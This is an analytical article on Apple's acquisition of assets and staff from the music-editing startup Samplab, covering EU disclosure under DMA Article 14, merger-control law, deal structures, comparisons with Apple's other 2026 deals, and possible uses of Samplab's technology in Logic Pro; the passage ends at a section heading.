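The DMA would have let Apple complete the Samplab deal the same day it sent its notice, because Article 14 imposes no pause on the companies and doesn't require anyone's approval. MacRumors wrote that the invrs.io entry followed "a four-month waiting period", which can mislead because in merger law a waiting period is a time when the companies may not complete their deal. The four months were only a delay before the entry became public.

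Merger control is a separate procedure under the EU Merger Regulation of 2004, which requires companies to notify the Commission of a large deal, wait for its decision, and drop the deal if the Commission prohibits it. The standard thresholds are a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion and an EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two of the companies. A company of about ten people falls far below the EU threshold. The DMA did not change these rules, so a gatekeeper buying a large digital company must follow both procedures.

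Under Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act, the Commission passes each notice on to the competition authorities of the member states. The article's last paragraph allows those authorities to use the notice to ask the Commission to examine the deal under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, a referral procedure for deals below the EU thresholds. A member state can use this procedure if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition on its own territory. If the Commission accepts the request, it examines the deal and can prohibit it.

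Which deals the Commission can review this way depends on which countries may refer them. In 2021 the Commission began to encourage referrals even from countries whose own merger rules didn't cover the deal. It wanted to review purchases of startups with little turnover but promising technology, and Wolters Kluwer mentions digital and pharmaceutical companies as the main targets. Legislators wrote Article 14 while this policy was in force, when a notice about a tiny startup could in principle have led to a full investigation at the request of any member state.

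The test case involved Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, which wanted to buy Grail, a company developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no turnover in the EU, and the deal fell below every member state's merger-review thresholds. The Commission nevertheless accepted a referral from France, which several other countries joined, and in 2022 it prohibited the purchase. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission had no right to take the case, because a national authority cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review under its own law.

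The Commission's annual report for 2025 reflects the ruling, describing referrals as possible "where Member States have national jurisdiction". Some countries can still refer small deals because their laws let competition authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer the chip company Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company. An Article 14 notice is most useful to these authorities because they can only call in a deal they know about.

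A referral of the Samplab deal was always unlikely. A member state would have needed jurisdiction over a deal for part of a very small Swiss company, and a reason to think the deal threatened competition in its own territory. Switzerland's competition authority doesn't receive notices under Article 14 of the DMA because Switzerland isn't an EU member state.

The Illumina ruling left national authorities another option available. In its 2023 *Towercast* judgment, the Court of Justice held that they can examine an acquisition after the fact as an abuse of a dominant position, even if the deal was too small for merger control. Wolters Kluwer points out that information from an Article 14 notice could lead to such a case. The standard is demanding, because an authority would have to show that Apple already dominated a market, such as music-production software, and that buying some of Samplab's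 assets substantially impeded competition in it.

The DMA's one power to stop acquisitions is outside Article 14. If the Commission finds through a market investigation that a gatekeeper has systematically broken its main duties under the DMA, it can temporarily ban the company from buying others in the affected services. The ban is a remedy for those violations, so the Commission can't impose it simply because it dislikes a deal that a gatekeeper has reported.

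### How many notices there are

The Commission's annual report gives the number of notices received in each year:

| Year | Notices from all gatekeepers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 16 |
| 2025 | 36 |
| Total | 55 |

The 2023 figure covers only about four months because the Commission designated the first gatekeepers that September. A better comparison is between 2024 and 2025, when the number of reported deals more than doubled. The seven gatekeepers reported an average of about five deals each in 2025.

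The report describes a "prevalence of transactions focusing on AI" among the 2025 notices but gives no figure. It adds that several involved hiring a company's staff. It's hard to tell from this how much gatekeepers' buying has grown. Some of the increase may come from gatekeepers reporting kinds of deals they would previously have considered outside the reporting duty, which would raise the totals even if they bought companies at the same rate as before.

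The May 2026 annual report has no total for 2026. *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers* (Mendes, 2026) counts at least four AI-related Apple deals disclosed on the list in 2026 by 9 October. Samplab brings the total to at least five. Because of the four-month delay, a count by publication date includes some notices from late 2025 and leaves out the most recent ones.

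### The arguments over the duty

The main argument for Article 14 is that it reveals deals that would otherwise stay hidden, as the Samplab deal probably would have. The Commission also values the notices because they help it spot trends across the digital sector, which would be hard to do from merger filings alone if most targets are too small to require a filing.

Before the DMA became law, AmCham EU, a lobby group for American companies in Europe, objected to including broad duties to report mergers. In its 2021 consultation response, *Ex-ante regulatory instrument of very large online platforms acting as gatekeepers*, it argued that a regulation outside the merger-control system shouldn't impose such duties, and asked legislators to clarify how the two systems would interact.

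One answer is that Article 14 serves purposes besides merger control. Wolters Kluwer lists four from the preamble to the DMA: reviewing who is a gatekeeper, keeping the list of designated services up to date, monitoring trends, and helping member states to refer deals. The first two have little to do with merger control. If Apple bought a messaging service with 50 million European users, for example, the Commission would need to know so it could decide whether to designate the service. This is a good defence of the duty in general, but a weaker one for applying it to very small companies. A note editor for musicians was never going to become a designated platform, and a referral was unlikely. The remaining value of the Samplab notice is as one data point in a trend, plus whatever the public gains from knowing about the deal.

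Wolters Kluwer also criticises the Commission's template for asking for more than Article 14 lists, and doubts that this is necessary and proportionate. But for a startup, the extra questions are the most important ones. The Commission can learn almost nothing from the turnover of a company with few sales and a valuable technology, but it can tell from the company's intellectual property and its overlap with the buyer's products whether the buyer is removing a possible competitor.

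Worry about "killer acquisitions", where a large company buys a small one to end a future threat, was part of the background to the DMA. Wolters Kluwer considers the evidence for them thin. Samplab's service closed after the deal, but a buyer that wants to build the technology into its own products would often close the original service too. Apple's account of the overlap with Logic Pro would help show which motive it had, but the public summary doesn't have to include it.

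Others think the duty is too weak. The public learns about deals late, from a text the buyer wrote, and the Commission can't use the notice to stop anything. There are partial answers to each complaint:

- The delay affects the public and not the regulators. The Commission receives the notice before the deal goes through, and it has to pass the information on to national authorities. But customers and competitors can't object to a deal they haven't heard of, and Samplab's service closed before the entry appeared.
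- The gatekeeper has to declare that its information is true, correct and complete, and it faces a fine if that is false. This discourages lying but does little about vague phrases such as "certain assets".
- Merger law already provides a way to block harmful deals, and Article 14 was meant to feed information into it. This answer was stronger before the Illumina ruling, when any member state could have asked the Commission to step in.

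Publishing the price or a list of the assets would require little extra work, since gatekeepers already send the Commission much of this information. The obstacle is business secrecy, because a gatekeeper could reasonably argue that sellers would use published prices in later negotiations, or that a list of assets would reveal an unreleased product. Those arguments weaken with time, so the Commission could in principle publish more after a year or two.

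The Commission has been reviewing the DMA and received over 450 contributions to its consultation. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes summary and responses to the consultation on the ongoing review*, the requests included stronger rules on interoperability, data access and data portability. It is unclear whether the review will change Article 14.

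## What kind of deal it was, compared with Apple's others

The entry describes a purchase of some assets together with job offers, although most headlines reported that Apple bought Samplab itself. *Apple Acquires Assets From AI Music Editing Startup Samplab* (Levytam, 2026) was more exact. Mendes's article has two titles, one in which Apple "acquires" the startup and one in which it "strikes deal with" it. The distinction matters because what happens to a seller's creditors, customers, employees and investors depends on exactly what the buyer bought.

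### The forms a deal can take

In a share purchase, the buyer pays a company's owners for their shares. The company remains the same legal entity and keeps its contracts, employees and debts, including any debts that nobody noticed during the negotiations. Apple bought PlasmaSolve this way.

In an asset purchase, the buyer pays the company itself and takes only the property listed in the contract, such as source code, trained models, patents or a brand. Large buyers often like this arrangement because liabilities such as an old tax bill or a lawsuit over training data normally stay with the seller.

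A licence is permission to use something without owning it. If the licence is exclusive, the owner can't give anyone else the same permission, whereas a non-exclusive licence lets the owner keep using the technology and license it to others, including the buyer's competitors.

A buyer can also pay a company for help in hiring its staff. The buyer could recruit them without the company's permission, but they may have promised not to compete with the company or not to take confidential knowledge with them. A hiring agreement with the company settles claims over those promises in advance.

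| | The seller's company | Debts | Customers | Staff | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | belongs to the buyer | stay in the company, so the buyer bears the risk | keep their contracts | keep their employer | sell their shares to the buyer |
| Asset purchase | stays with its old owners, with cash in place of the assets | usually stay with the seller | stay with the seller unless their contracts move too | stay unless the buyer hires them or the law moves them | receive money through the company, after its creditors |
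| Licence | keeps its property and can go on trading | stay | stay | stay | benefit from the fees through the company |
| Hiring agreement | may lose the people who ran it | stay | stay, but the company may be unable to serve them | sign new contracts with the buyer | benefit only from what the buyer pays the company |

The word "acqui-hire" describes the buyer's purpose, not the form of the deal, so it doesn't fit into this table. *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, defines it as the acquisition of a small company mainly to hire its employees. A buyer can do this through any of the four forms. Apple reportedly bought the Canadian company DarwinAI in 2024 to build up its AI team, which would make that deal an acqui-hire even if Apple bought every share. The European Commission notes in its May 2026 report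 on the DMA that acqui-hires don't always involve shares or assets.

Acqui-hires can set founders and investors against each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer will spend 3 million francs in total on a company that owes 400,000 francs and is one-fifth owned by an outside investor. If the buyer pays the whole sum for the assets, 2.6 million francs remain after the debts, and the investor's share is 520,000. If the buyer pays 1 million for the assets and gives the founders the other 2 million as signing bonuses and stock, only 600,000 remain after the debts, and the investor's share is 120,000. Investors often negotiate the right to be paid before the founders, but that right doesn't cover a salary or bonus from the founders' new employer.

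### Where Samplab fits

Judging by the entry, the Samplab deal was an asset purchase combined with hiring. If so, the existing owners would have kept Samplab GmbH, which would have held Apple's payment and whatever Apple didn't take. Owners typically pay the company's remaining bills and dissolve it, though they can also use it for another business unless they have promised the buyer not to.

The Swiss commercial register is a good place to check this, because it lists every GmbH's members and their stakes, and records liquidations. If it listed an Apple subsidiary as Samplab's new owner, Apple would have bought the company itself, which is more than the entry describes. A liquidation under the old owners would fit an asset purchase.

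The form of the deal also affects customers' chances of getting a refund. Someone with nine months left on a yearly plan presumably had a contract with Samplab GmbH. Unless Apple took over the contracts, any claim would be against Samplab, which could pay only from whatever money it had left. If Apple had bought Samplab's shares instead, the claim would still be against Samplab, but Apple would own the company and would have both the money to pay and a reputation to protect.

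However, a service can also close after a share purchase. MacRumors reported that Apple acquired Buddybuild, a Canadian service for app developers, in 2018 and ended support for it on 31 March 2021. Customers could use Buddybuild for about three years after the acquisition, while Samplab's customers lost their service about three months after the June agreement.

Apple's plan to make offers to chosen employees is weak evidence that it saw itself as buying separate items rather than a working business. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, when an employer transfers a business or part of one, the affected employees move to the new owner automatically unless they object, so they don't need job offers. But Apple used the same words about PlasmaSolve, whose employees would have come with the company anyway.

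Whether the deal was also an acqui-hire depends on whether Apple mainly wanted the founders, Fritsche and Hutter, or their software. The entry doesn't settle that, because either motive could explain both clauses. Even if Apple wanted only the founders, it would have a good reason to buy their code. If they built a note editor at Apple while Samplab GmbH owned the original, that company or a later owner could accuse them of copying it. A buyer interested only in the software would probably also want the people who understood it.

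### Whether some assets and some staff make a concentration

Apple reported the deal under Article 14 of the DMA, which covers only concentrations. Whether the deal was a concentration depends on the following steps, and only the last is seriously in doubt.

1. Article 14 takes its definition of a concentration from Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation, but not that regulation's turnover thresholds.
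2. Under Article 3, the buyer must gain lasting control of a business or part of one, meaning the possibility of exercising decisive influence over it. A buyer can gain control by purchasing shares or assets, by contract, or by any other means, so the fact that Apple didn't buy shares in Samplab doesn't rule out a concentration.
3. The assets have to amount to a business. The Commission's jurisdictional notice of 2008, which explains how it interprets Article 3, requires a presence on the market and a turnover that one can clearly attribute to the assets. A customer base can be enough, and so can patents or a brand if they bring in turnover. A licence with no other assets counts only if it is exclusive, at least in some territory, and transfers the activity that earns the money.
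4. Employees can form part of the business. The notice discusses this for outsourcing, where a company hands an internal department to an outside supplier. The transfer can be a concentration if the assets and staff allow the supplier to serve other customers too, immediately or soon afterwards.
5. The assets and employees that Apple took from Samplab met this standard.

Samplab had a business in June 2026, since it was selling two paid plans, but it is unclear how much of that business Apple bought. If the purchase included the brand, the customer accounts and the working software, the deal was very probably a concentration. Closing the service in September wouldn't change that, because a company that controls a business is free to close it.

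The question is harder if Apple took only the source code and the two founders. On a strict reading of the notice, the turnover then stayed with Samplab GmbH until the service closed, and Apple never acquired a business. On a looser reading, the code and the founders were the business, because together they could have put the same product back on sale within months. Apple may well have received the web address too, but that probably makes little difference, because an address that redirects to Apple's home page earns nothing by itself.

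There are good objections to the looser reading. Fritsche and Hutter could resign after their notice period, so it is odd to say Apple has lasting control of what they know. Also, if Apple had recruited them through an ordinary job advertisement, nobody would have called it a merger, even if Samplab had closed as a result.

Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's top competition official, took the opposite view, arguing that merger reviews should treat a company's workforce as an asset and not merely as individual hires, according to the business news site PYMNTS. In a case like Samplab's, the strongest reason for this view is the agreement with the employer. Ordinary recruitment would have given Apple two engineers who weren't allowed to reuse their old code, whereas the deal may have given it the engineers, the code and the right to use them together, which is much closer to buying the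 company.

### Microsoft and Inflection

The Commission took a position on a similar question in 2024, when Microsoft made a deal with Inflection, an American AI company known for its chatbot Pi. That March, Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. PYMNTS puts the deal's value at $650 million. Microsoft didn't buy the company, which continued under new management and focused on selling AI services to businesses.

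A non-exclusive licence would not be a concentration by itself under the 2008 notice. But the Commission considered the licence and the hiring together and concluded that they were a concentration, because they gave Microsoft what it needed to take over Inflection's market position.

Inflection's turnover was too low for the deal to meet the normal EU thresholds, so the Commission could examine it only if member states asked. Seven did, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024 because of the Illumina ruling. The Commission therefore never issued a formal decision on the deal, and Microsoft had nothing to challenge in court.

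Bird & Bird reports that Microsoft disputed that the hires and agreements were a concentration. The UK competition authority, which applies a somewhat different test, decided that it could review the deal and then cleared it. Germany's authority decided in November 2024 that the deal was a concentration under German law, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for a review.

Apple bought Samplab's assets outright, whereas Microsoft took only a licence that Inflection could also have sold to others. That makes the case for calling the Samplab deal a concentration stronger than it was for Inflection. The evidence on hiring is weaker, because Microsoft is known to have hired most of Inflection's staff, while nobody outside the Samplab deal knows how many people Apple hired. Under the Commission's reasoning about Inflection, the Samplab deal would probably also be a concentration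 if Apple hired both founders and bought the note editor's code, but probably not if it hired one engineer and bought a patent.

The European Commission has not turned that reasoning into a general rule. In its May 2026 report, it wrote that whether acqui-hires are concentrations "requires a case-by-case analysis". Its examples, taken from the notices it had received, were Google's deals with Upollo, Logic and Rhythm, and HTC, and Amazon's deal with Pixwise. The report doesn't give the outcome of the analysis for any of them.

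The Commission's new merger guidelines don't resolve the question either. It announced them on 7 December 2026 for deals that companies notify from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). They contain the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions, which could matter for small technology companies like Samplab. But merger guidelines explain how the Commission judges a deal's effect on competition once it has the power to review it. *New Draft EU Merger Guidelines*, a summary of the April draft by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes parts on general principles, competitive assessment and the protection of legitimate interests, but none on what counts as a concentration. The new guidelines replace two older sets on assessing mergers, not the jurisdictional notice.

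### What Apple's decision to report shows

By sending a notice, Apple treated the Samplab deal as one that Article 14 covered, or at least might cover. The Commission publishes summaries of such deals without having to rule on whether each one is a concentration, so publishing this summary doesn't mean that it agreed.

Although only concentrations need reporting, the fact that Apple reported the Samplab deal is not reliable evidence that it acquired a working business. Apple also reported a deal with WhyLabs, an AI-monitoring company, which *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators* (Boyce, 2025) describes simply as a deal to hire employees. Its notice on Animato, the maker of video-chat avatars, covered hiring, patent applications and a non-exclusive licence. If Apple applied the 2008 notice strictly, it might well have left out one or both of these deals. It seems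 more likely that Apple reports deals of this type whenever there is doubt, which would be sensible given the possible fine.

Reporting a hiring deal as a concentration also makes it harder for a company to argue later that merger law doesn't apply. Microsoft had reason to care about this while authorities in several places were examining its $650 million arrangement. The drawback was small for Apple, because its purchase of a few assets from a company with perhaps two remaining employees was unlikely to face a merger review whatever Apple called it.

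### Apple's other deals made public in 2026

The table below compares the Samplab deal with other Apple deals that became public during the year. Its main sources are MacRumors for the deals up to August and Mendes for Huxe, an AI audio company.

| Company | Product | Apple notified the Commission | Deal became public | What Apple obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ai | AI technology for audio | date not reported | 29 January 2026 | the company, for a reported sum near $2 billion |
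| Kuzu | graph database | date not reported; deal completed in October 2025 | by 11 February 2026 | the company, according to reports |
| invrs.io | AI-guided optical design | October 2025 | February 2026 | certain assets and the sole employee |
| Patchflyer | Color.io, a colour-grading tool | date not reported; purchase in January 2026 | by 11 May 2026 | the company, according to reports, and its owner as an employee |
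| Animato | avatars for video chats and tutoring | January 2026 | by 19 May 2026 | a non-exclusive licence, patent applications and the chance to hire staff |
| Rabbit 3 Times | Play, an app design tool | February 2026 | late June 2026 | certain assets and the right to hire certain employees |
| SigScalr | SigLens, for analysing computer logs | March 2026 | by 13 July 2026 | certain assets and employees |
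| PlasmaSolve | plasma simulation | early 2026 | 3 August 2026 | all the shares, and certain employees |
| Huxe | AI audio briefings | date not reported | by 9 October 2026 | an acqui-hire, according to Mendes |
| Samplab | note editing in recorded music | June 2026 | 19 October 2026 | certain assets and employees |

Reports that Apple bought Kuzu and Patchflyer as whole companies may be using "acquire" as loosely as many reports did for Samplab. MacRumors describes Patchflyer as a one-person company owned by Jonathan Ochmann, whom Apple now employs. Buying such a company's main product and hiring its owner would look almost the same to outsiders as buying its shares.

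Apple acquired selected assets and hired selected staff from Samplab, as it did in the invrs.io, Play and SigScalr deals. Apple was using similar wording at least a year earlier. *Apple reports acquisition of some staff and assets of AI company Pointable* (Comte, 2025) quotes a notice that Apple "will acquire certain assets from and hire certain North American-based employees" of Pointable.

A public summary that mentions "assets" can refer to anything from a few files to most of what a company owns. For example, Chowdhry (2026), in *Apple*, reports that in an earlier deal, in January 2025, Apple acquired technology, intellectual property and physical assets from TrueMeeting, an avatar company. Boyce mentions only TrueMeeting's "assets and staff".

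Of these deals, the purchase of invrs.io looks most like an acqui-hire. Martin Schubert founded the company in 2023 and appears to have been its only employee. According to the notice quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Next Acquisition Revealed*, it developed open-source frameworks for research in photonics, the engineering of light. Apple could have tried the published tools under their open-source licence without buying the company's assets, but that would not have given it Schubert's full-time work. The purchase may also have covered unpublished code or let Apple use the published code on different terms, but Schubert was probably the main attraction.

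A similar argument applies to SigScalr, which also had an open-source product, though less strongly because the company was more than one person. Samplab, by contrast, published neither its code nor its method, so Apple could not have studied the note editor's inner workings without an agreement. This makes it more plausible that Apple wanted the assets for their own sake, but Apple could also have considered the existing code out of date and wanted the founders to start again.

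The Animato deal shows how a company can obtain a team and access to its technology without buying the technology itself. Under the terms that Chowdhry reports, Animato kept its intellectual property, except for the patent applications, and could in principle license it to someone else, but it stopped offering its products. Its app Call Annie, which gave ChatGPT an animated face for spoken conversations, is discontinued, and both of its listings are gone from the App Store. Francesco Rossi, who founded Animato in 2022, had worked at Apple for seven years, so if he was among those Apple hired, it may already have known his work well.

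A licence lets Apple use Animato's technology, while owning any patent granted from the applications would let Apple stop others from using the invention. It is unclear from the Samplab entry whether Apple bought either kind of right.

Huxe, like Samplab, worked on AI audio, and it was probably similar in size. Mendes reports that three developers who had worked on NotebookLM, Google's AI research assistant, announced the company in mid-2025. Its app generated spoken briefings from a user's email and calendar and podcast-style conversations about chosen topics. If the Commission waited at least four months before publishing, Apple had reported the Huxe deal by about 9 June. Apple may therefore have agreed to the two audio deals close together, although the companies' products had little in common.

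Similar closures have followed different kinds of deals with Apple. Kuzu's website went offline and its code archive became read-only, Animato withdrew its apps, and Samplab stopped operating. A product's closure is therefore poor evidence of whether Apple bought the company or only some of its assets.

The Q.ai deal was much larger than the others. Apple confirmed to Reuters in January 2026 that it had acquired the Israeli startup, and sources cited by the Financial Times put the price close to $2 billion. MacRumors calls it Apple's second-biggest acquisition, behind the $3 billion purchase of the headphone and music company Beats in 2014. Apple confirmed the Q.ai deal promptly, whereas several of the small ones became known only when the Commission published its summaries.

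Samplab seems to be the most recent of these deals to have attracted news coverage, but Apple may have made others since June. Deals appear on the list at least four months after Apple reports them, so one reported in late August could not appear before late December. A brief entry about an obscure company can also be on the list for some time before a journalist notices it.

### What the deals show about Apple's AI spending

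Apple has repeatedly made small deals for technology and people since long before the DMA. It bought more AI companies than any other buyer between 2016 and 2020, ahead of Accenture, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, according to figures from the research company GlobalData that MacRumors reported in 2021. Outsiders can now see more of Apple's deals, including some that involve only one person.

Apple's spending on these deals is much harder to estimate, because none of the entries includes a price and Q.ai is the only company in the table with a widely reported one. If the nine others cost an average of $10 million each, they came to $90 million together, less than a twentieth of the reported price of Q.ai; at an average of $100 million, they came to $900 million, nearly half of it.

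Reported prices for older deals don't narrow this range much. MacRumors relayed reports of about $100 million for Mobeewave, a payments company, and several tens of millions for Camerai, which made photography software. Both companies had larger teams than Patchflyer or invrs.io. A one-person business could have sold for far less, but a rare skill or a valuable patent could also have raised the price. The form of a deal is not a reliable guide to its price either, as Microsoft's $650 million arrangement with Inflection showed.

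Deals can be counted even when their prices are missing. Comte called Pointable Apple's sixth AI-related acquisition since December 2023, or roughly one every three months up to May 2025. Mendes counted at least five in 2026, including Samplab, or about one every two months. The apparent increase is uncertain because the two writers may have defined "AI-related" differently, and because there are so few deals that one or two more or fewer would change the rate considerably.

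The label "AI deals" is imprecise, and a total based on it would combine very different technologies. Samplab used neural networks to edit music, invrs.io worked on AI-guided design of optical parts, and Huxe generated speech and text. The total would also leave out companies such as PlasmaSolve, whose products Apple might use to develop AI hardware or for something else.

The Commission's list also leaves out AI spending on ordinary hiring, salaries, data centres and the use of other companies' models. A licence or a small investment that gives the buyer no control over a business doesn't have to appear either. The number of entries in a year therefore doesn't show how much Apple spent on AI, which could be a lot in a year with few entries or little in a year when it bought a dozen tiny companies.

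## What Apple could use Samplab's technology for

Most reporters guessed that Apple wanted Samplab's tools for Logic Pro. AppleInsider wrote that Apple would probably extend Logic's stem splitting and add a way to edit individual notes in chords. Cattafesta's (2026) headline began with "Logic Pro", and Kolacz wrote that the tools could go into Logic or GarageBand. Apple has not confirmed any of this.

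Other outlets repeated the guess with more certainty. 杨, relaying AppleInsider, expects Apple to build the technology into Logic, and the summary line of the same article presents this as Apple's intention. The stronger wording isn't based on any new information.

Logic is still a reasonable guess for where Apple will use Samplab's technology, if Logic lacks something Samplab had and Apple tends to use the music companies it buys this way.

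### What Logic Pro can already do

Apple introduced Logic's stem separator, Stem Splitter, in May 2024 with *Logic Pro takes music-making to the next level with new AI features* (2024). It split a recording into drums, bass, vocals and other instruments, according to RedShark News' *Big upgrades across Mac and iPad for Logic Pro*. Samplab 2 offered the same four stems. A year later, Apple announced separate guitar and piano stems in *Logic Pro amplifies beat making on Mac and iPad* (2025).

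Logic's Flex Pitch tool lets users change the notes in a recording. It shows the notes it detects as bars on a grid, and the user drags a bar up or down to change its pitch, or sideways to change its timing. Apple's *Logic Pro User Guide for Mac* also describes controls for a note's length, volume, vibrato and formants. Samplab's editor was similar, but it also worked on chords. On the guide's page about automatic pitch correction, Apple warns that Flex Pitch can be accurate only for single-note recordings and advises users to keep chords out. Dragging notes by hand relies on the same detected notes as automatic correction, so chords should cause trouble there too.

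Version 13, released in November 2026, doesn't seem to have changed this. Apple's *Logic Pro for Mac release notes* list two changes to the Flex tools, and neither concerns chords. A new feature named Poly Pitch lets someone playing a software instrument bend several notes separately, but unlike Samplab's editor, it has no effect on recordings.

Logic's Chord ID feature can also detect the chords in a recording. Magnetic Magazine's *Apple Creator Studio adds new Logic Pro tools for producers* (2026) reports that Apple rebuilt the feature in June 2026 to recognise extended chords, which have extra notes on top, and inversions, in which the lowest note is not the root.

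| What Samplab offered | Closest tool in Logic Pro 13 | What Samplab could add |
|---|---|---|
| Editing notes in chords | Flex Pitch, for single notes | the ability to work on chords |
| Detecting chords | Chord ID | probably little |
| Replacing a chord in a recording | none in Apple's documentation | the whole function |
| Splitting a song into four stems | Stem Splitter, with six stems and separate drums | probably little |
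| Converting audio to MIDI | conversion of notes found by Flex Pitch | conversion of chords |
| Turning a short sample into an instrument (Resynthesizer) | Sample Alchemy, which also resynthesises samples | perhaps a different sound |

The table supports only half of AppleInsider's prediction. Apple had the most to gain from Samplab's note editing. Logic already produced more stems than Samplab 2, although Samplab may still have had separation technology that Apple wanted, because it advertised what 杨 translates as fine-grained stem separation.

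Stem Splitter has made this gap more noticeable. A producer can extract a vocal or bass line from a song and correct it with Flex Pitch. Since May 2025, producers have also been able to extract piano parts, but Logic has no good way to edit them.

Samplab's chord replacement would also fit Logic's Chord Track, which holds a song's chords. Logic's software musicians, called Session Players, follow this track. Since version 11.2, replacing the chord progression immediately triggers a new performance from the keyboard player, according to Apple's *Logic Pro for Mac 11 release notes*. A guitar recording in the same project keeps the old chords. With software like Samplab's, Logic could change the guitar's notes to match the new ones. None of the sources suggests that Apple is planning this, but it would be a more distinctive addition than another stem.

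Some rivals already cover parts of the gap. FL Studio has had stem separation since 2023, and Ableton added it to Live in late 2025. Kirn (2026) writes in *Logic Pro 13 gets touch right, but stumbles on "intelligent assistant"* that stem splitting "seems to be every developer's obsession these days". Editing notes inside chords is less common, but Melodyne offers it, as does RipX, a program from the British company Hit'n'Mix that shows a whole song as movable notes.

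Logic users can already change one note in a piano chord without leaving the program if they buy Melodyne. Apple's *Logic Pro User Guide* covers plugins that use ARA 2, a standard that gives an outside editor such as Melodyne direct access to the audio on a track. This makes a built-in tool less urgent for Apple, though one would save users the extra purchase and could work with the Chord Track.

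### Apple's earlier purchases of music companies

Apple acquired Logic in July 2002 by buying Emagic, the German company that developed it. MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Emagic* (2002) reports that over 200,000 musicians used Logic and that Apple would end Emagic's Windows products on 30 September. This is the clearest case of an acquisition reaching Apple's music software, but it is a poor guide to Samplab because Apple bought a whole company with an established product, which it has sold ever since.

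Redmatica is a closer match. The Italian company made tools for managing samples, and an Italian regulatory document revealed its sale to Apple in 2012. 9to5Mac relayed a report that Redmatica had about €100,000 in yearly revenue, noted that it had only a few employees, and suggested the deal was an acqui-hire. A Redmatica customer commenting on MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring Italian Digital Audio Editing Software Firm Redmatica* (2012) predicted that Apple might build the sample manager into Logic.

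At least one Redmatica product seems to have survived in Logic. Synthtopia listed AutoSampler among Redmatica's products, a program that automatically recorded a synthesizer and turned the recordings into a playable instrument. Logic now has a plugin called Auto Sampler that does the same job, and Apple's notes for version 13 mention a fix for it. The shared name and function make it very likely that Apple's plugin came from Redmatica's program. Redmatica's other tools are harder to trace, because Apple could have reused their code under new names or dropped it.

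Apple also bought Camel Audio, a British company that made a synthesizer called Alchemy and stopped selling its products in January 2015. iClarified's *Apple Acquires Camel Audio* passed on a guess that Apple would put the company's features into Logic or GarageBand, the same guess that reporters made about Samplab. Apple did add Alchemy to Logic in an update that September, and the instrument is still there.

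The outcome of the AI Music deal is much less clear. Bloomberg reported in February 2022 that Apple had bought the London startup, whose software generated soundtracks that could change with a listener's activity, such as the intensity of a workout. No Apple feature is named after it. The Session Players of 2024 also generate music, but they grew out of Drummer, a virtual musician that Apple added to Logic in 2013. AI Music's engineers may have worked on Session Players, on something in Apple Music, or on a project that Apple never released.

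Three of the four purchases led to something recognisable in Logic. That gives the guess about Samplab some support, but four cases are few, and successes are easier to find because an unused purchase leaves no product to trace back to it. The three companies whose work reached Logic also had finished tools for musicians that Apple could include almost unchanged. Samplab had such a tool too, so it is more like Redmatica and Camel Audio than AI Music.

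Apple's purchase of MotionVFX, a maker of video effects, is a more recent precedent. KMUG's *애플의 창작 도구 인수, Creator Studio 강화로 이어질까* (2026) groups Samplab with MotionVFX and Color.io, which Apple also bought, and reads all three purchases as a way to strengthen Apple Creator Studio, a subscription that bundles Logic with other creative apps. It notes that nobody knew when the technologies would reach those apps. Four weeks later, on 18 November 2026, Apple released a version of its video editor, Final Cut Pro, with MotionVFX's templates and effects built in, according to MacRumors' *Apple Creator Studio Gets New AI Features* (2026). Templates are much easier to move into another program than a neural network that runs on a server, so the release is better evidence of Apple's strategy than of how soon Samplab's tools might appear.

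### Whether Samplab's work is in Logic Pro 13

Apple announced the next version of Logic on 27 October 2026, eight days after the Samplab entry appeared. In the announcement, which MacDailyNews reprinted as *Apple Creator Studio adds powerful new AI features* (2026), Apple promised "an enhanced Stem Splitter that now separates drums". The new version was out by 6 November, according to iMagazine's *Apple rusza z aktualizacjami Creator Studio* (2026).

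Stem Splitter can now divide a drum part into kick, snare, hi-hat, toms, cymbals and everything else. *Logic Pro's November Update Adds an AI Assistant and Smarter Music Tools* (Patrick, 2026) explains that users can isolate, replace or rebalance drum parts without the original multitracks, the separate recordings from each microphone. For example, someone with only a finished stereo recording could make a weak snare louder. Kirn's review describes the same function but doesn't assess how well it works. Overall, Kirn didn't find version 13 to be a major departure from earlier releases.

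There is no direct evidence of a connection with Samplab, although the timing might suggest one. Apple's release notes don't mention the company. Separate drums are also a natural next step for a tool that Apple had already extended in 2025, and Apple is well placed to build this feature itself. To train a neural network to separate drums, developers need mixed drum parts along with each piece on its own. Logic's virtual drum kits can play each piece on its own channel, so Apple could generate as many of these examples as it wanted.

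The rebuilt Chord ID was almost certainly Apple's own work, because Apple released it in June, the same month it reported the deal. Samplab also detected chords, so if the feature had come out in November, many people would have mistakenly credited Samplab.

Whether Apple had time to use Samplab's technology in Logic Pro 13 depends on when it received the code. The Commission's publication rule implies that Apple sent its notice by 19 June, at least 20 weeks before the release, but it may not have received the code then. If the transfer took place when the service closed on 17 September, Apple had only 40 days before the announcement and 50 before iMagazine reported the release. Companies normally spend the last weeks before a release testing and fixing what they already have.

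Twenty weeks might be enough to connect an existing, well-tested network to a button Logic already had. A new note editor would take much more work, because Apple would have to connect it to Logic's undo history, tempo and chord tools, and project saving, and test it on many kinds of music. Camel Audio's synthesizer took about eight months to add to Logic, even though it already ran on users' own computers. The lack of a chord editor in version 13 therefore shows very little about Apple's plans. If Logic still lacks one in a year or two, that would be better evidence that Apple wanted Samplab for something else.

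### Moving the work from servers to the user's computer

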